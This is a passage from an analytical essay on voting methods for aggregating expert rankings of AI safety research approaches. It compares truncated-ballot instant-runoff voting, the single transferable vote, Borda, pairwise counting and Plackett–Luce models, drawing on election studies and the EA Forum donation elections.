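Dickerson, Martin and McCune (2023), in *An Empirical Analysis of the Effect of Ballot Truncation*, did the same kind of recount with 1,171 elections, most of them for Scottish local councils. They criticise the earlier collection for including races that someone won outright in the first round and races in which voters could not rank everyone. Both kinds of race should make the 25 per cent figure too low, because an outright majority wins at any ballot length and three-place ballots do not record the lower rankings that might have changed the result.

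With those races excluded, Dickerson and colleagues found that ballot length could change the winner in 26 per cent of elections, almost the same share as with them included. They nevertheless conclude that limits on ballot length rarely matter, because most of the changes occur when the ballot goes from one place to two or three.

| Ballot length | Elections tested | Same winner as without a limit |
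|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,171 | 76.1% |
| 2 | 1,139 | 89.7% |
| 3 | 1,073 | 96.8% |
| 4 | 926 | 98.9% |
| 5 | 708 | 99.7% |

So the two studies largely agree on the facts. Asking for a single favourite gives a different winner from ranked ballots in about one election in four, while asking for three does so in about one in thirty. This is a good reason for a survey of safety methods never to ask only for the best one.

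The Scottish elections are somewhat imperfect evidence because nearly all of them filled several seats, and Dickerson and colleagues recounted them as if each had filled only one. They expected this to exaggerate the effect of limiting ballot length, because these races tend to be close when counted for a single winner. Among the 132 real single-winner elections, a limit of two or more places changed the result in only three.

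Both groups of researchers warn that they could test only one of the two ways a limit on ballot length can matter. They assumed that a voter with fewer places would list the same favourites in the same order, but real voters may adapt. Dickerson and colleagues describe a Minneapolis voter who fears that none of her three favourites can win, so she ranks three stronger candidates she likes less.

Experts could do the same. In the thirty-expert example, the seven who favour adversarial training all prefer scalable oversight to interpretability. If they foresaw interpretability's win at ballot length 1 and voted for scalable oversight instead, scalable oversight would win by 15 to 10. Experts in a one-off survey rarely know how the others will vote. Members of a Delphi panel see each other's answers between rounds, so they are better able to adapt.

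#### Agreement among the voters

Short ballots do the least harm when voters have similar preferences. Ayadi, Ben Amor and Lang (2020), in *Approximating Voting Rules from Truncated Ballots*, simulated elections with the Mallows model, which starts from one central ranking and makes a ballot less likely the more pairs of candidates it reverses. A parameter between 0 and 1 sets the spread. Near 0, almost everyone submits the central ranking, and at 1, every ranking is equally likely. With seven candidates and a low value of this parameter, ranking two candidates per ballot was enough to find the right winner every time under the rules they tested. Tomlinson and colleagues cite an earlier simulation that showed the same tendency for instant-runoff voting.

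At the other extreme, Tomlinson and colleagues gave 1,000 simulated voters random rankings. With three places per ballot, the chance of electing the candidate who would win with full rankings fell below one half once there were 12 candidates. They also simulated voters and candidates spread along a single scale, such as left to right, with each voter preferring the nearer candidates. In that simulation, the chance fell below one half at nine candidates, but ballots that covered more than half of the candidates almost always elected the same winner as full rankings.

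Safety experts probably fall between these extremes, since the MIT Delphi study and Baig and colleagues both point to partial agreement. Elections are probably closer to agreement because they tend to have a few well-known front-runners. Tomlinson and colleagues suggest that this is why real elections produce fewer changes of winner than their simulations with evenly spread preferences.

### Whether a panel behaves like an electorate

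The evidence that three places are nearly always enough comes from elections with thousands of voters and about seven candidates. McCune and Naber report a median turnout of 4,863 across 1,070 Scottish elections. But an expert panel may have thirty members and a list of twenty methods.

In a small group, it takes fewer people ranking the methods differently to change the order of elimination. A gap of two votes between the bottom candidates is rare in an election with 5,000 ballots but normal with thirty experts and five methods. In the third round of the example, at ballot length 3, A is separated from both B and C by a single ballot.

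Resampling the ballots from a 2014 council race in Berkeley, California, shows the effect of the number of voters alone. Lori Droste beat Mike Cohen by 2,072 to 2,056 and would have won at every ballot length. Dickerson and colleagues drew 1,000 new elections from the same ballots, each with only 1,001 voters, which is still far more than a panel of thirty. Two candidates won at different ballot lengths in 383 of these elections, and three candidates did in three. When the new elections were as large as the original, none had more than two winners.

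Todd and Volić analysed 22,309 polls from a free voting website, and only 73.6 per cent had a pairwise winner, meaning an option that beat each of the others head to head. All but two of 538 American ranked-choice elections had one. The polls with a pairwise winner averaged 33 ballots and nine options, which is close to the size of many expert panels. Exact ties between two options must account for some of the difference between the polls and the elections, since ties are common with a few dozen ballots and almost unknown with 70,000. When there is no pairwise winner, whether because of ties or cycles, the result can easily depend on the details of the counting rule.

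The most relevant real election may be one of the 87 votes inside organisations. It had 26 candidates and 104 voters, roughly the proportions of a survey on safety methods. Of the 168 elections Tomlinson and colleagues studied, it was the only one with three different winners, and the winner switched back and forth among them as the ballots grew longer. One case cannot show how often this happens, and many of the other 86 votes had no such problem.

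So missing places rarely change the result of a typical public election with at least three places per ballot. This is much less safe to assume for a small panel with a long list and substantial disagreement, which is when organisers are most tempted to use short ballots.

Organisers can run part of the test on their own data by counting top-3 ballots at lengths 1, 2 and 3, and by redrawing the ballots at random to see how often the winner changes. If the winner changes between lengths 2 and 3, a fourth place might well have changed it again. If the winner stays the same, that is weaker evidence that a fourth place would not have changed it. For example, Dickerson and colleagues report that in a 2021 by-election for the Isle of Bute ward in Scotland, Kim Findlay wins at lengths 1, 2 and 3, but Liz McCabe wins at length 4.

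#### Surveys of safety methods

Nobody appears to have published a survey of AI safety methods that counts ranked ballots by elimination. The closest may be *Expert Survey* (2025), in which 53 specialists rated the importance and tractability of 105 areas of research on making AI reliable and secure, but did not rank the areas. The survey multiplies the two ratings to measure how promising each area is.

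Elimination would work badly on a list of that length. Suppose the 53 specialists had each ranked their top three of the 105 areas. At most 53 areas could have received a first place, so at least 52 would have been eliminated immediately, even one that half the panel had ranked second. Many of the remaining areas would have had only one first place, so the tie-break would have decided which to remove first, and each removal would have transferred a ballot and affected the next tie. A panel of this size could sensibly use elimination only after another procedure had cut the list to perhaps five or ten candidates.

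### Adding a choice, and raising one

An advantage of instant-runoff voting for short ballots is that listing a further choice can never hurt an earlier one, a property voting theorists call "later-no-harm". It follows from step 4, because a ballot moves to its next name only after every earlier name on it has been eliminated.

Suppose nine experts compare A, B and C. Four list only A, three list only B, and two put C first. If those two list only C, then C is eliminated, their ballots are exhausted, and A wins by 4 to 3. If they add B as a second choice, C is still eliminated, but B wins by 5 to 4. Adding B did not hurt their favourite, and it changed the winner to one they prefer. Under the Borda count, adding a second choice can hurt the first.

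An expert who understands the rule has no tactical reason to leave a place empty, so a blank is more likely to mean that she had no opinion or no room. This works only if the organisers announce the rule in advance and handle ties carefully. If methods A and B tie for last place and the organisers eliminate the one with fewer second places, an expert who ranked A first and B second could help to eliminate A.

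This protection applies only to adding names to a ranking. Experts can still get a worse result by putting their favourite method first. In the thirty-expert example, the ten experts who favour interpretability rank adversarial training last, yet it wins when ballots have three or more places. If four of the ten had put their second choice, dangerous-capability evaluations, first, that method would have won by 17 to 13, an outcome all ten prefer. Researchers call this a compromise failure. A check of 182 American elections that went past the first round found seven such failures, according to *Ranked Choice Bedlam in a 2022 Oakland School Director Election* (2023).

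Ranking a candidate higher can also make it lose. Adversarial training (C) wins under the thirty experts' full rankings. If two of the ten interpretability supporters moved it from last place to first and kept the others in the same order, the first places would be 8 for A, 8 for B, 9 for C, 4 for D and 1 for E.

E goes out and its ballot moves to B. D goes out and its four ballots move to C. The totals are now 8 for A, 9 for B and 13 for C, so A goes out instead of B. A's eight remaining ballots move to B, because their next two choices, D and E, are already out. B, scalable oversight, wins by 17 to 13.

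Adversarial training lost the election after gaining two supporters and losing none. In the original count, it faced interpretability in the final round and won easily. The two new supporters switched from interpretability, which was then eliminated before the final. Adversarial training faced scalable oversight instead, which most of the experts prefer to it.

Something similar could have happened in the 2021 Minneapolis city council race that Robin Wonsley Worlobah won. According to *An Examination of Ranked Choice Voting in the United States, 2004-2022* (2023), Worlobah would have lost if 456 of the voters who ranked Yusra Arab first and Worlobah second had ranked Worlobah first instead. In Todd and Volić's head-to-head totals, Worlobah beat Arab by 15 votes but lost to Cam Gordon by 73. With fewer first-place votes, Arab would have been eliminated before Gordon, and Worlobah would have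 faced him instead.

The check of 182 American elections found only three cases of this kind, so they are rare in public voting. Although the rule is usually defended on the grounds that nobody would plan such a manoeuvre, *An Evaluation of Borda Count Variations Using Ranked Choice Voting Data* (2025) argues that nobody needs to, because debates, endorsements and scandals move votes during any campaign. The same can happen when an expert panel votes, discusses the results and votes again. If the discussion persuades two members of a method's merits, the method could drop from first place to second for that reason alone, and anyone who compared the two results would conclude that the discussion had gone against it.

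## Choosing several methods at once: quotas and transferred votes

Instant-runoff voting picks one winner, but funders of safety research usually want several. The UK AI Security Institute's Alignment Project funded 60 proposals, and even small programmes tend to back more than one method because any one may fail.

The simplest approach is to rank the methods and fund them from the top until the money runs out. This works if the value of each method doesn't depend on what else the funder pays for, but often it does. Suppose a funder can afford two of three projects. The first two are interpretability projects, each with a 40 per cent chance of working, but they rest on the same assumption about how models store information, so they will either both work or both fail. The third is an oversight project with an independent 30 per cent chance. Every well-informed expert would rank the oversight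 project last. But funding both interpretability projects gives a 40 per cent chance that something works, while funding one of them and the oversight project gives 58 per cent (1 − 0.6 × 0.7).

Rankings of single projects cannot contain this information, however long they are. Organisers could ask about sets instead, but 24 methods make 2,024 possible sets of three. It would be easier to ask each expert which method should be funded next if their favourite already had its money. Uuk and colleagues asked experts for combinations but counted each measure separately, so their list may not be a combination that any of the experts would recommend.

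Voting rules for several winners deal with a different problem, which is that experts disagree and the largest group can win every grant.

### The single transferable vote

The single transferable vote, used to elect Scottish councils, extends instant-runoff voting by adding a quota, the number of votes that guarantees a candidate a place. The usual choice is the Droop quota, which for n ballots and k places is n/(k + 1), rounded down, plus one. If 30 experts are choosing two methods, the quota is 11. Two methods can each reach 11 votes, but three cannot, because that would take 33 votes.

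The count runs like an instant-runoff count, with three changes.

1. A candidate wins a place by reaching the quota. Eliminations happen only in rounds when nobody new has reached it.
2. A winner's votes above the quota are its surplus. Each of its ballots moves to the next available name at a reduced value, which is the surplus divided by the candidate's total, and keeps that value if it moves again.
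3. The count goes on until all the places are full. If there are only as many candidates left as places, they all win, even below the quota.

Suppose thirty experts compare two interpretability projects, X1 and X2, and two oversight projects, Y1 and Y2, for two grants. Eighteen rank them X1, X2, Y1, Y2, and twelve rank them Y1, Y2, X1, X2. X1 starts with 18 votes and Y1 with 12. Both reach the quota of 11, so each group's first choice gets a grant.

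The organisers might instead hold an instant-runoff count, delete the winner from every ballot and count again. X1 would win by 18 to 12, and then X2 would win by the same margin. The same eighteen experts would choose both projects, because their ballots would still count in full after electing X1. With ten grants and ten projects of each kind, those eighteen would choose all ten winners. The single transferable vote, with a quota of 3, would split the grants six to four.

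Whether the twelve experts should get a grant depends on whether their ballots express preferences or estimates of what will work. In either case, the rule spreads grants over experts who disagree, not over methods that complement each other. If all thirty experts had ranked the projects X1, X2, Y1, Y2, then X1 would have kept 11 votes and passed 19 to X2, and interpretability would have won both grants. In the example where the two interpretability projects work or fail together, a unanimous panel would lead the funder to the worse pair.

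### When a surplus has nowhere to go

Suppose 22 experts rank the projects X1, X2, Y1, Y2, five rank them Y1, Y2, X1, X2, and three rank them Y2, Y1, X1, X2. X1 has 22 votes, twice the quota of 11. It keeps 11, and its ballots move to X2 at half value. X2 then has 11 votes, which meets the quota, so interpretability wins both grants.

If each expert may name only one project, X1 still wins with a surplus of 11, but that surplus can't transfer because none of its ballots has a second name. X2 is eliminated with no votes, then Y2 with three, and Y1 takes the second grant with five votes out of thirty. Cutting the ballot from two places to one therefore moves a grant from a camp of 22 experts to a camp of eight.

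In an instant-runoff count, an expert's short ballot stops counting once every method on it has been eliminated. The single transferable vote has the same problem, and it can also waste part of an expert's vote when their favourite wins easily, because a short ballot may list no other method to receive the surplus.

When some ballots are shorter than others, the result can depend on how the transfer rule treats ballots with no next name. Suppose the form allows two names, but eleven of the 22 ballots for X1 list no one else. Under the rule above, every ballot moves at half value, so X2 receives 5.5 votes and the other 5.5 are lost. Y2 is then eliminated, Y1 rises to eight votes, and Y1 wins the second grant. Under another convention, only ballots with a next name carry the surplus, so the eleven that list X2 move at full value and X2 wins. Organisers who expect short ballots need to choose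 a convention before they count.

A group large enough to elect one winner may need quite long ballots to be sure of doing so. Suppose there are two grants, and eleven experts prefer five interpretability projects to everything else, though in different orders. The other nineteen split 10 to 9 between two oversight projects. With full rankings, one interpretability project eventually ends up with all eleven votes and reaches the quota. If each ballot has only three places, three of the eleven might leave that project off. It would then have at most eight votes and be eliminated, and both grants would go to oversight.

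With many grants, short ballots can leave much of the outcome to chance. In the example with ten grants, suppose the experts in each camp agree on the order of their projects but may list only three. Each camp wins three grants, and a tie-break would assign the other four because none of the remaining projects has any votes.

### Other ways to choose a set

The quota is also 11 when the thirty experts choose two of the five methods, and no method reaches it in the first round. With ballots of length 2, the eliminations are the same as for a single winner until only interpretability (A) and scalable oversight (B) remain, and those two receive the grants. With ballots of length 3, the four ballots transferred from dangerous-capability evaluations (D) bring adversarial training (C) to exactly 11 votes. C receives a grant with no surplus to transfer, B is eliminated with nine votes to A's ten,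 and A receives the other grant.

Interpretability therefore wins a grant at both lengths, although 20 of the 30 experts rank it last. That is defensible if the ballots are preferences, but if they are estimates, the funder is paying for the method that two-thirds of the panel expects least from. Dangerous-capability evaluations win no grant, although 25 experts rank them first or second.

A simpler rule has no quota and eliminates candidates until only as many remain as there are grants. The result can differ from the single transferable vote only if someone has a surplus before the last elimination. In the example with 22 interpretability supporters, X1 would keep all 22 votes, X2 would be eliminated first, and Y1 would win the other grant even with full rankings. If the 22 split their first places evenly between X1 and X2, both would win. The rule therefore rewards a camp that can coordinate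 its votes, which experts filling in a survey separately can't do.

Some proportional rules don't require experts to rank the methods. In proportional approval voting, each expert ticks the methods she supports. She gives a set one point if it contains one of her ticked methods, 1 + 1/2 if it contains two, 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 if it contains three, and so on, and the set with the most points wins. Suppose there are two grants, and camps of 18 and 12 experts each tick their own two projects. The larger camp's projects, X1 and X2, score 18 × 1.5 = 27 together, while one project from each camp scores 18 + 12 = 30, so each camp gets one grant. With camps of 22 and 8, X1 and X2 score 33 and a mixed pair still scores 30, so the larger camp wins both. With two camps and two grants, a camp wins both if it is more than twice as large as the other.

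Organisers could apply this rule to a survey like the MIT Delphi study, where experts chose three risks without ordering them, as long as they kept each expert's choices together. Published percentages aren't enough, because they don't show which choices came from the same person.

The table compares the rules on the same ballots. The approval column counts every name on a ballot as an approval, except on full rankings, where it counts only the top two.

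| Ballots | Single transferable vote | Instant-runoff, run twice | Last two left | Proportional approval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Camps of 18 and 12, full rankings | X1, Y1 | X1, X2 | X1, Y1 | one X and one Y |
| Camps of 22 and 8, full rankings | X1, X2 | X1, X2 | X1, Y1 | X1, X2 |
| Camps of 22 and 8, length 1 | X1, Y1 | X1, Y1 | X1, Y1 | X1, Y1 |
| Five methods, length 2 | A, B | B, D | A, B | B, D |
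| Five methods, length 3 | A, C | C, B | A, C | C, D |

Approval voting selects dangerous-capability evaluations at both ballot lengths because it counts second and third choices from the start. The other method it selects still changes with ballot length.

### The Effective Altruism Forum's donation elections

The closest real examples to a vote on safety methods are probably the donation elections on the Effective Altruism Forum, a discussion site for people who try to use evidence to do the most good. The Forum held these elections in 2023, 2024 and 2025, and each time three winners shared a fund. The voters were Forum users rather than experts, and AI safety charities competed with charities working on malaria nets and shrimp welfare.

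*Meet the candidates in the Forum's Donation Election (2023)* (Lizka, 2023) lists 24 candidates, including the Long-Term Future Fund, which makes grants for AI safety among other things, and the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which works on the risks of advanced AI. The election fund totaled $34,856, and 341 people voted.

#### Points in 2023

Each voter divided points among as many charities as she liked instead of ranking them, and the organisers rescaled every ballot to the same total. They wanted to know how strongly people felt, for instance whether someone thought one charity should get a hundred times as much as another. They removed the charity with the fewest points, shared out its supporters' points among their other choices in proportion to what they had given each, and repeated this until three charities remained. If all of a voter's charities had been removed, the organisers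 split her points equally among the remaining ones.

Rethink Priorities, a research organisation, started with 13 per cent of the points and won. The Long-Term Future Fund started second with 10 per cent, but two charities that had started with 9 per cent each overtook it, and it was the last to be eliminated. Only 28 per cent of voters had given it any points, compared with 33 to 41 per cent for the winners, so it probably gained less from transfers.

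Projects on catastrophic risks received 22 per cent of the initial points but none of the money. The single transferable vote would not have guaranteed them a place either, because its quota for three winners is just over 25 per cent.

One voter complained that supporting a second charity could hurt the first. Suppose that before the last elimination, other voters have given A 933 points, B 977, C 1,000 and D 1,001, and one more voter has 100 points to divide. If she gives A 60 and B 40, A has the lowest total, 993, and is eliminated. If she gives A everything, B is eliminated instead. If she gives A 70 and B 30, C is eliminated and both her charities win. A ranked ballot would have avoided this problem, because her second choice would receive nothing while her first was still in the race.

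#### Recounting points as rankings

After the election, the organiser recounted the points as ranked ballots and found that the result depended heavily on small decisions, such as whether to use every charity on a ballot or only the top ten. One version ignored any charity that had received less than 5 per cent of a voter's points and ordered equal scores at random. It produced the same three winners, but two of them were so close that they sometimes swapped places when the random order changed. The organiser had picked the 5 per cent cut-off before seeing the result, but still warned people not to trust that result much.

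A voter objected that the cut-off misread some ballots. This voter had in effect ranked the charities, giving almost all the points to the first, almost all the rest to the second, and so on. A cut-off of 5 per cent would delete most of that ranking. The organiser replied that few people had voted this way. The typical voter gave her favourite twice as many points as her second choice, and only seven voters gave their favourite at least twenty times as many.

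Counting approvals also required a decision about how many of a voter's points counted as approval. When any points counted, the winners stayed the same. A minimum of 10 per cent of a voter's points changed little, but a minimum of 20 per cent moved the Long-Term Future Fund, the main AI safety funder on the list, into the top three. Whether it qualified for a share of the money therefore depended on the minimum chosen. Organisers who turn experts' ratings into rankings or ticks have to make the same decision.

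#### Rankings in 2024

The next year, the Forum switched to ranked ballots, which the organisers considered much simpler. Voters could rank any number of charities, and the count eliminated charities until three remained. A running tally was visible once 100 people had voted, and voters could change their ballots until the deadline. The organisers explicitly allowed tactical voting.

According to *2024 Donation Election Results* (2024), 485 people voted, but only 359 ballots counted towards the final split because the other 126 ranked none of the winners. The final votes in the table are calculated from the shares of the money.

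| Charity | First places | Ballots ranking it anywhere | Final votes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rethink Priorities | 32 | 249 | 133 |
| EA Animal Welfare Fund | 60 | 251 | 116 |
| Shrimp Welfare Project | 36 | 260 | 110 |
| Against Malaria Foundation | 44 | 187 | out |
| Pause AI US | 43 | 166 | out |
| Wild Animal Initiative | 24 | 192 | out |

Pause AI US, which campaigns for a halt to the development of advanced AI, had more first places than two of the three winners, and would have finished third of these six if only first places had counted. It also seems to have been divisive. One commenter found that ten of the 44 people who ranked every charity put it last, more than for any other candidate. The commenter thought the last places were mostly noise, and those 44 people are a small and unusual part of the electorate, but the shorter ballots couldn't have shown this opposition.

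The Against Malaria Foundation was eliminated last, and 27 of its votes moved to Rethink Priorities, 11 to the Animal Welfare Fund and 10 to the Shrimp Welfare Project. Before that, the three had 106, 105 and 100 votes. With 485 ballots and three places, the quota is 122, so no candidate would have had a surplus to transfer by then. The single transferable vote would therefore have chosen the same winners as this election, which eliminated candidates until three were left.

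The order of the winners was less secure. If the count had continued to a single winner, the Animal Welfare Fund would have won, even though Rethink Priorities received the most money. A critic of the counting method compared the charities head to head and found the Shrimp Welfare Project slightly ahead of both, with 50.3 per cent against Rethink Priorities and 50.9 per cent against the Animal Welfare Fund. The three had nearly equal support, and their shares of the money were fairly close, from 31 to 37 per cent.

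Sharing money in proportion to votes also partly makes up for the lack of surplus transfers. In the example with 22 interpretability supporters, X1 would receive 22/30 of the money and Y1 8/30, roughly the share each camp could claim. This works for a charity that can use almost any sum, but a small research team may not be able to spend three times what it asked for.

#### Complaints and the 2025 vote

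The most persistent complaint was that counting only current first choices ignores most of what voters wrote and can eliminate a widely liked charity because similar charities split its support. The critic who made the head-to-head comparison accepted that the method picked the right three charities in 2024. Another commenter replied that the election mattered more for getting people to discuss their priorities and collecting data about them than for dividing a small fund.

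Other complaints concerned the number of winners. One voter argued that the last five charities remaining in 2024 represented the electorate better than the last three, since some people had ranked one of those five but none of the three. The 2023 organiser had already said the limit of three was probably a mistake, because people whose favourites lost would like some of the money to go to those favourites. But paying every candidate its share would have meant many tiny transfers, each with its own overhead.

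The limit of three winners stayed in 2025. *Meet the Candidates* (2025) lists three organisations working on AI safety and its governance (Apart Research, Forethought and MATS Research) and a Longview Philanthropy fund for reducing catastrophic risks. None of them won. The Animal Welfare Fund took 44 per cent of the money, and the Shrimp Welfare Project and the Against Malaria Foundation took exactly 28 per cent each, which implies they had the same number of votes. The rules in *Donation Election 2025* (2025) break ties for last place at random, so with two winners instead of three, chance would have decided which of these two charities received any money.

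## Borda, pairwise and statistical counting compared with elimination

Voters in the Forum's donation elections complained that an elimination count uses only the highest remaining option on each ballot. The Borda count, head-to-head comparison and statistical models use every ranked option. On the thirty experts' full rankings, these rules all put dangerous-capability evaluations (D) first, while instant-runoff voting eliminates them in the second round. An elimination count can drop a ballot once all its options are eliminated, but a rule that compares every method on every ballot needs a way to treat the methods left unranked.

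### Points for each place

With m methods, the Borda count gives m − 1 points for a first place, m − 2 for a second place and so on down to zero. Each ranking therefore gives a method one point for every method ranked below it, so its total equals the number of head-to-head votes it wins against all its rivals. D wins 17 votes against scalable oversight (B), 20 against interpretability (A), 22 against adversarial training (C) and 29 against training-data filtering (E), for a total of 88 points.

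*Approximating Voting Rules from Truncated Ballots* describes giving the methods that a short ballot omits either zero points each or equal shares of the leftover points. If a ballot ranks two of five methods, the leftover points are 2, 1 and 0, so equal sharing gives each omitted method one point.

| Ballots | Omitted methods | A | B | C | D | E |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full rankings | – | 40 | 67 | 54 | 88 | 51 |
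| Length 3 | Score zero | 40 | 53 | 54 | 87 | 36 |
| Length 3 | Share the leftover points | 50 | 60 | 59 | 87.5 | 43.5 |
| Length 2 | Score zero | 40 | 47 | 28 | 79 | 16 |
| Length 2 | Share the leftover points | 60 | 64 | 51 | 84 | 41 |

Dangerous-capability evaluations win easily in every row, but interpretability rises from last place to third when the organisers limit ballots to two names. If methods left off a ballot score zero, interpretability keeps all 40 of its points, because the twenty experts who put it last gave it none on the full ballot. Its rivals lose the points they had earned from middle rankings. If the methods left off a ballot share the leftover points instead, interpretability gains one point from each of those twenty experts.

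The two conventions also produce different second places at length 3. Adversarial training leads scalable oversight 54 to 53 if blanks score zero but trails 59 to 60 if they share points. For a funder with two grants, the choice between these methods would depend on how blanks are scored.

*Strategic Voting Axioms for Multiwinner Elections* (2026) has a more generous convention, which scores every omitted candidate as if it stood in the highest empty place. On ballots of length 2, each omitted method gets two points, and the totals are D 89, B 81, A 80, C 74 and E 66. The order is the same under all three conventions, but D leads B by only 8 points here, compared with 20 when omitted methods share the remaining points equally and 32 when they score zero. So the size of a lead on short ballots is a poor measure of how strongly the panel supports the winner.

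One argument for points systems is that if two panels separately elect the same candidate, they also elect it when their ballots are combined. *Approximating Voting Rules from Truncated Ballots* proves that a rule for top-k ballots is a points system if and only if it has this property, treats all candidates alike, treats all voters alike, and lets enough copies of one set of ballots outweigh any other fixed set.

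Instant-runoff voting fails on the property about two groups. Suppose the thirty experts had answered in two sittings of fifteen.

| First choice | First sitting | Second sitting |
|---|---|---|
| A | 6 | 4 |
| B | 2 | 6 |
| C, with B second | 2 | 2 |
| C, with D second | 0 | 3 |
| D | 4 | 0 |
| E | 1 | 0 |

With full rankings, scalable oversight wins an elimination count in both sittings, beating interpretability 9 to 6 in the first and adversarial training 10 to 5 in the second. If the organisers count the same thirty ballots together, adversarial training wins. Anyone who pools ballots from two workshops and counts them by elimination could get such a reversal, and would have trouble explaining it to the participants.

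### Head-to-head counting

A head-to-head count of short ballots usually assumes that all the omitted candidates tie with one another and rank below the listed ones. *Controlling Borda Elections by Adding or Deleting either Votes or Candidates* (2024) defines a truncated vote this way. Under this assumption, a ballot that lists neither candidate in a pair adds no vote to either side.

| Pair | Full rankings | Length 2 |
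|---|---|---|
| D against B | 17–13 | 17–13 |
| D against A | 20–10 | 15–10 |
| D against C | 22–8 | 22–7 |
| D against E | 29–1 | 25–1 |
| B against C | 19–11 | 9–7 |
| B against A | 20–10 | 13–10 |
| B against E | 15–15 | 12–5 |
| C against E | 15–15 | 7–5 |
| C against A | 20–10 | 7–10 |
| E against A | 20–10 | 5–10 |

D is the pairwise winner with both full rankings and two-name ballots. Its narrowest win is over B, by four votes, and shortening the ballots doesn't change that result because all thirty experts have B or D among their first two choices. Shortening does distort the lower places, in the same way as in the Borda count. Interpretability loses to all four rivals on full rankings, but with two names per ballot it beats adversarial training and data filtering and comes third.

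Organisers who distrust the assumption about blanks might count only the pairs in which an expert listed both methods, but this gives a much worse result here. At length 2, D would lose to A by 10 to 0, to B by 8 to 0 and to C by 3 to 0. All 21 experts who listed D with one of these methods put D second, and the count leaves out their preference for D over the methods they didn't list.

Several rules turn the head-to-head results into a ranking. Copeland's rule counts wins, with half a point for a tie, and on full rankings gives D 4, B 2.5, E 2, C 1.5 and A 0. The maximin rule scores each method by the votes it gets in its worst contest. It places interpretability (A) third with 10 votes, ahead of C with 8 and E with 1, although A loses to both. Hosseini, Mandal and Puhan (2024), in *The Surprising Effectiveness of SP Voting with Partial Preferences*, give a similar example with 100 invented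 voters, 56 of whom rank the same candidate last. Borda, Copeland, maximin and Schulze's rule all elect the same winner but place that candidate anywhere from second to fourth. Elimination would elect a different candidate, who loses to the other rules' winner by 68 to 32.

Kemeny's rule chooses the order of methods that disagrees least with the ballots, counting one disagreement each time an expert placed two methods the other way round. On the thirty full rankings, the minimum is 103 disagreements out of 300, and three orders achieve it. All three start with D, end with A, and place B above C, but E can go anywhere between D and A because it ties with both B and C. On short ballots, the rule counts only the pairs that each ballot orders. At length 2 it gives the single order D, B, A, C, E. Kemeny's rule suits the reading of ballots as estimates. If each ballot is a noisy copy of one correct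 ranking, as in the Mallows model, the order with the fewest disagreements is also the one that makes the whole set of ballots most probable. The drawback is the amount of calculation. Five methods have 120 possible orders, but 24 methods have about 6 × 10²³, so a computer needs shortcuts to search them.

Schulze's rule is mainly a way of dealing with cycles. Suppose thirty experts prefer X to Y by 18 to 12, Y to Z by 20 to 10 and Z to X by 22 to 8. The rule allows a method to beat another indirectly, through a chain of victories that is as strong as its weakest victory. Y loses to X directly, but the weakest victory in the chain from Y to Z to X has 20 votes, which is stronger than X's 18 votes against Y. Doing this for each pair gives the order Y, Z, X. In effect the rule overturns the narrowest victory in the cycle. When there is a pairwise winner, as in the earlier thirty-expert example,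 the rule always elects that method. With short ballots, the result can also depend on whether the strength of a victory means the winner's votes or the margin. On full rankings the two measures always agree about which of two victories is stronger. In the earlier example with ballots of length 2, D's weakest victory is over A if strength means votes (15, against 17 over B) and over B if it means margin (four, against five over A).

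### Models of how experts choose

A statistical model assumes that experts choose with some randomness and estimates the quantities that would best explain their ballots. The Plackett–Luce model gives each method a positive weight and treats a ranking as a series of choices. The expert first picks a favourite from all the methods, then picks again from the rest, and each time a method's chance is its weight divided by the summed weights of all the methods she has not yet chosen. For a ballot that lists A and then D out of five methods, the probability is

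w(A) / [w(A) + w(B) + w(C) + w(D) + w(E)] × w(D) / [w(B) + w(C) + w(D) + w(E)].

A ballot with k names contributes k such fractions. The likelihood is the product of all the ballots' probabilities, and a computer finds the weights that maximise it. If the weights add up to 100 per cent, each weight is the model's estimate of the chance that an expert ranks that method first. The table gives the weights fitted to the thirty experts' ballots, rounded to whole percentages.

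| Ballots | A | B | C | D | E |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full rankings | 5 | 22 | 14 | 43 | 15 |
| Length 2 | 18 | 22 | 12 | 41 | 7 |
| Length 1 | 33 | 27 | 23 | 13 | 3 |

When each ballot lists only one method, the weights are just the shares of first places, so a sophisticated model adds nothing to a simple count. With two methods per ballot, D is already far ahead under the model, but interpretability rises from last place to third there too.

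The model assumes nothing about how an expert would order the methods she omitted, but it does assume that she considered each of them at every step and preferred another. If she overlooked a method or didn't understand it, the omission counts against it unfairly. If the experts have marked the methods they feel able to judge, the organisers can partly fix this by leaving the unmarked ones out of each expert's denominators. A method that appears on no ballot still gets a weight of zero. Many of the 105 research areas in *Expert Survey* would probably have received zero if each specialist had listed only three.

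The model also assumes that all the experts share one set of weights and differ only by chance. The thirty experts don't fit this assumption. The weights from their full rankings imply that about 13 of them should put D first and fewer than two should put A first, but four put D first and ten put A first. If twenty experts put interpretability last and ten put it first, the model represents them as one group with a low opinion of interpretability and a few odd answers. A funder who reads only the weights would not learn that there were two camps. Analysts can fit separate weights for different groups, but thirty ballots are too few to do that reliably.

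#### Reporting the uncertainty

Compared with a points total, a statistical model adds a standard way of reporting how far the estimates could be off. The analyst can derive an interval for each weight from how quickly the likelihood falls as the weight moves away from its best value. She can also refit the model to many random resamples of the ballots, or report the probability that each method has the largest weight.

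The intervals for a small panel are wide. At length 1, interpretability's 33 per cent has a 95 per cent interval from about 16 to 50 per cent, and D's 13 per cent has one from about 1 to 26 per cent. Simpler counts are also uncertain. D beats B by 17 to 13, but a fair coin tossed thirty times gives 17 or more heads 29 per cent of the time. If the thirty experts were a random sample of a larger community, that community might well prefer scalable oversight. These calculations assume that the experts formed their opinions separately, so shared sources make the true uncertainty larger than the interval.

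#### Bradley–Terry and pairs of methods

When there are only two methods to choose from, the Plackett–Luce formula becomes the Bradley–Terry model, in which A beats B with probability w(A) / [w(A) + w(B)]. This suits surveys that ask experts to compare two methods at a time. *Maximizing the efficiency of human feedback in AI alignment* (Chouliaras and Chatzopoulos, 2025) compared the model with a simple count of wins in a simulation of 100 items with known values. With about 550 randomly chosen pairs, Bradley–Terry recovered the values better than the win count. Win counts from all 4,950 possible pairs had a correlation of about 0.96 with the true values, and Bradley–Terry needed about 20,000 random pairs to match that.

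This makes sense because a win over a strong rival is better evidence than a win over a weak one. The model takes that into account and the win count does not, though this matters less once all the methods have faced the same opponents. A panel that shows each expert a few pairs from a long list will have sparse data, so it should probably use the model. The model's advantage might be smaller in practice, since the simulated judges behaved much as it assumes.

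Organisers could also break ranked ballots into pairs and fit a Bradley–Terry model to them, but they should ignore the confidence intervals that ordinary software reports, because it treats the pairs as independent. A two-name ballot over five methods yields seven pairs, so thirty experts would appear to supply 210 independent judgements, although each made only two choices.

### What elimination does better

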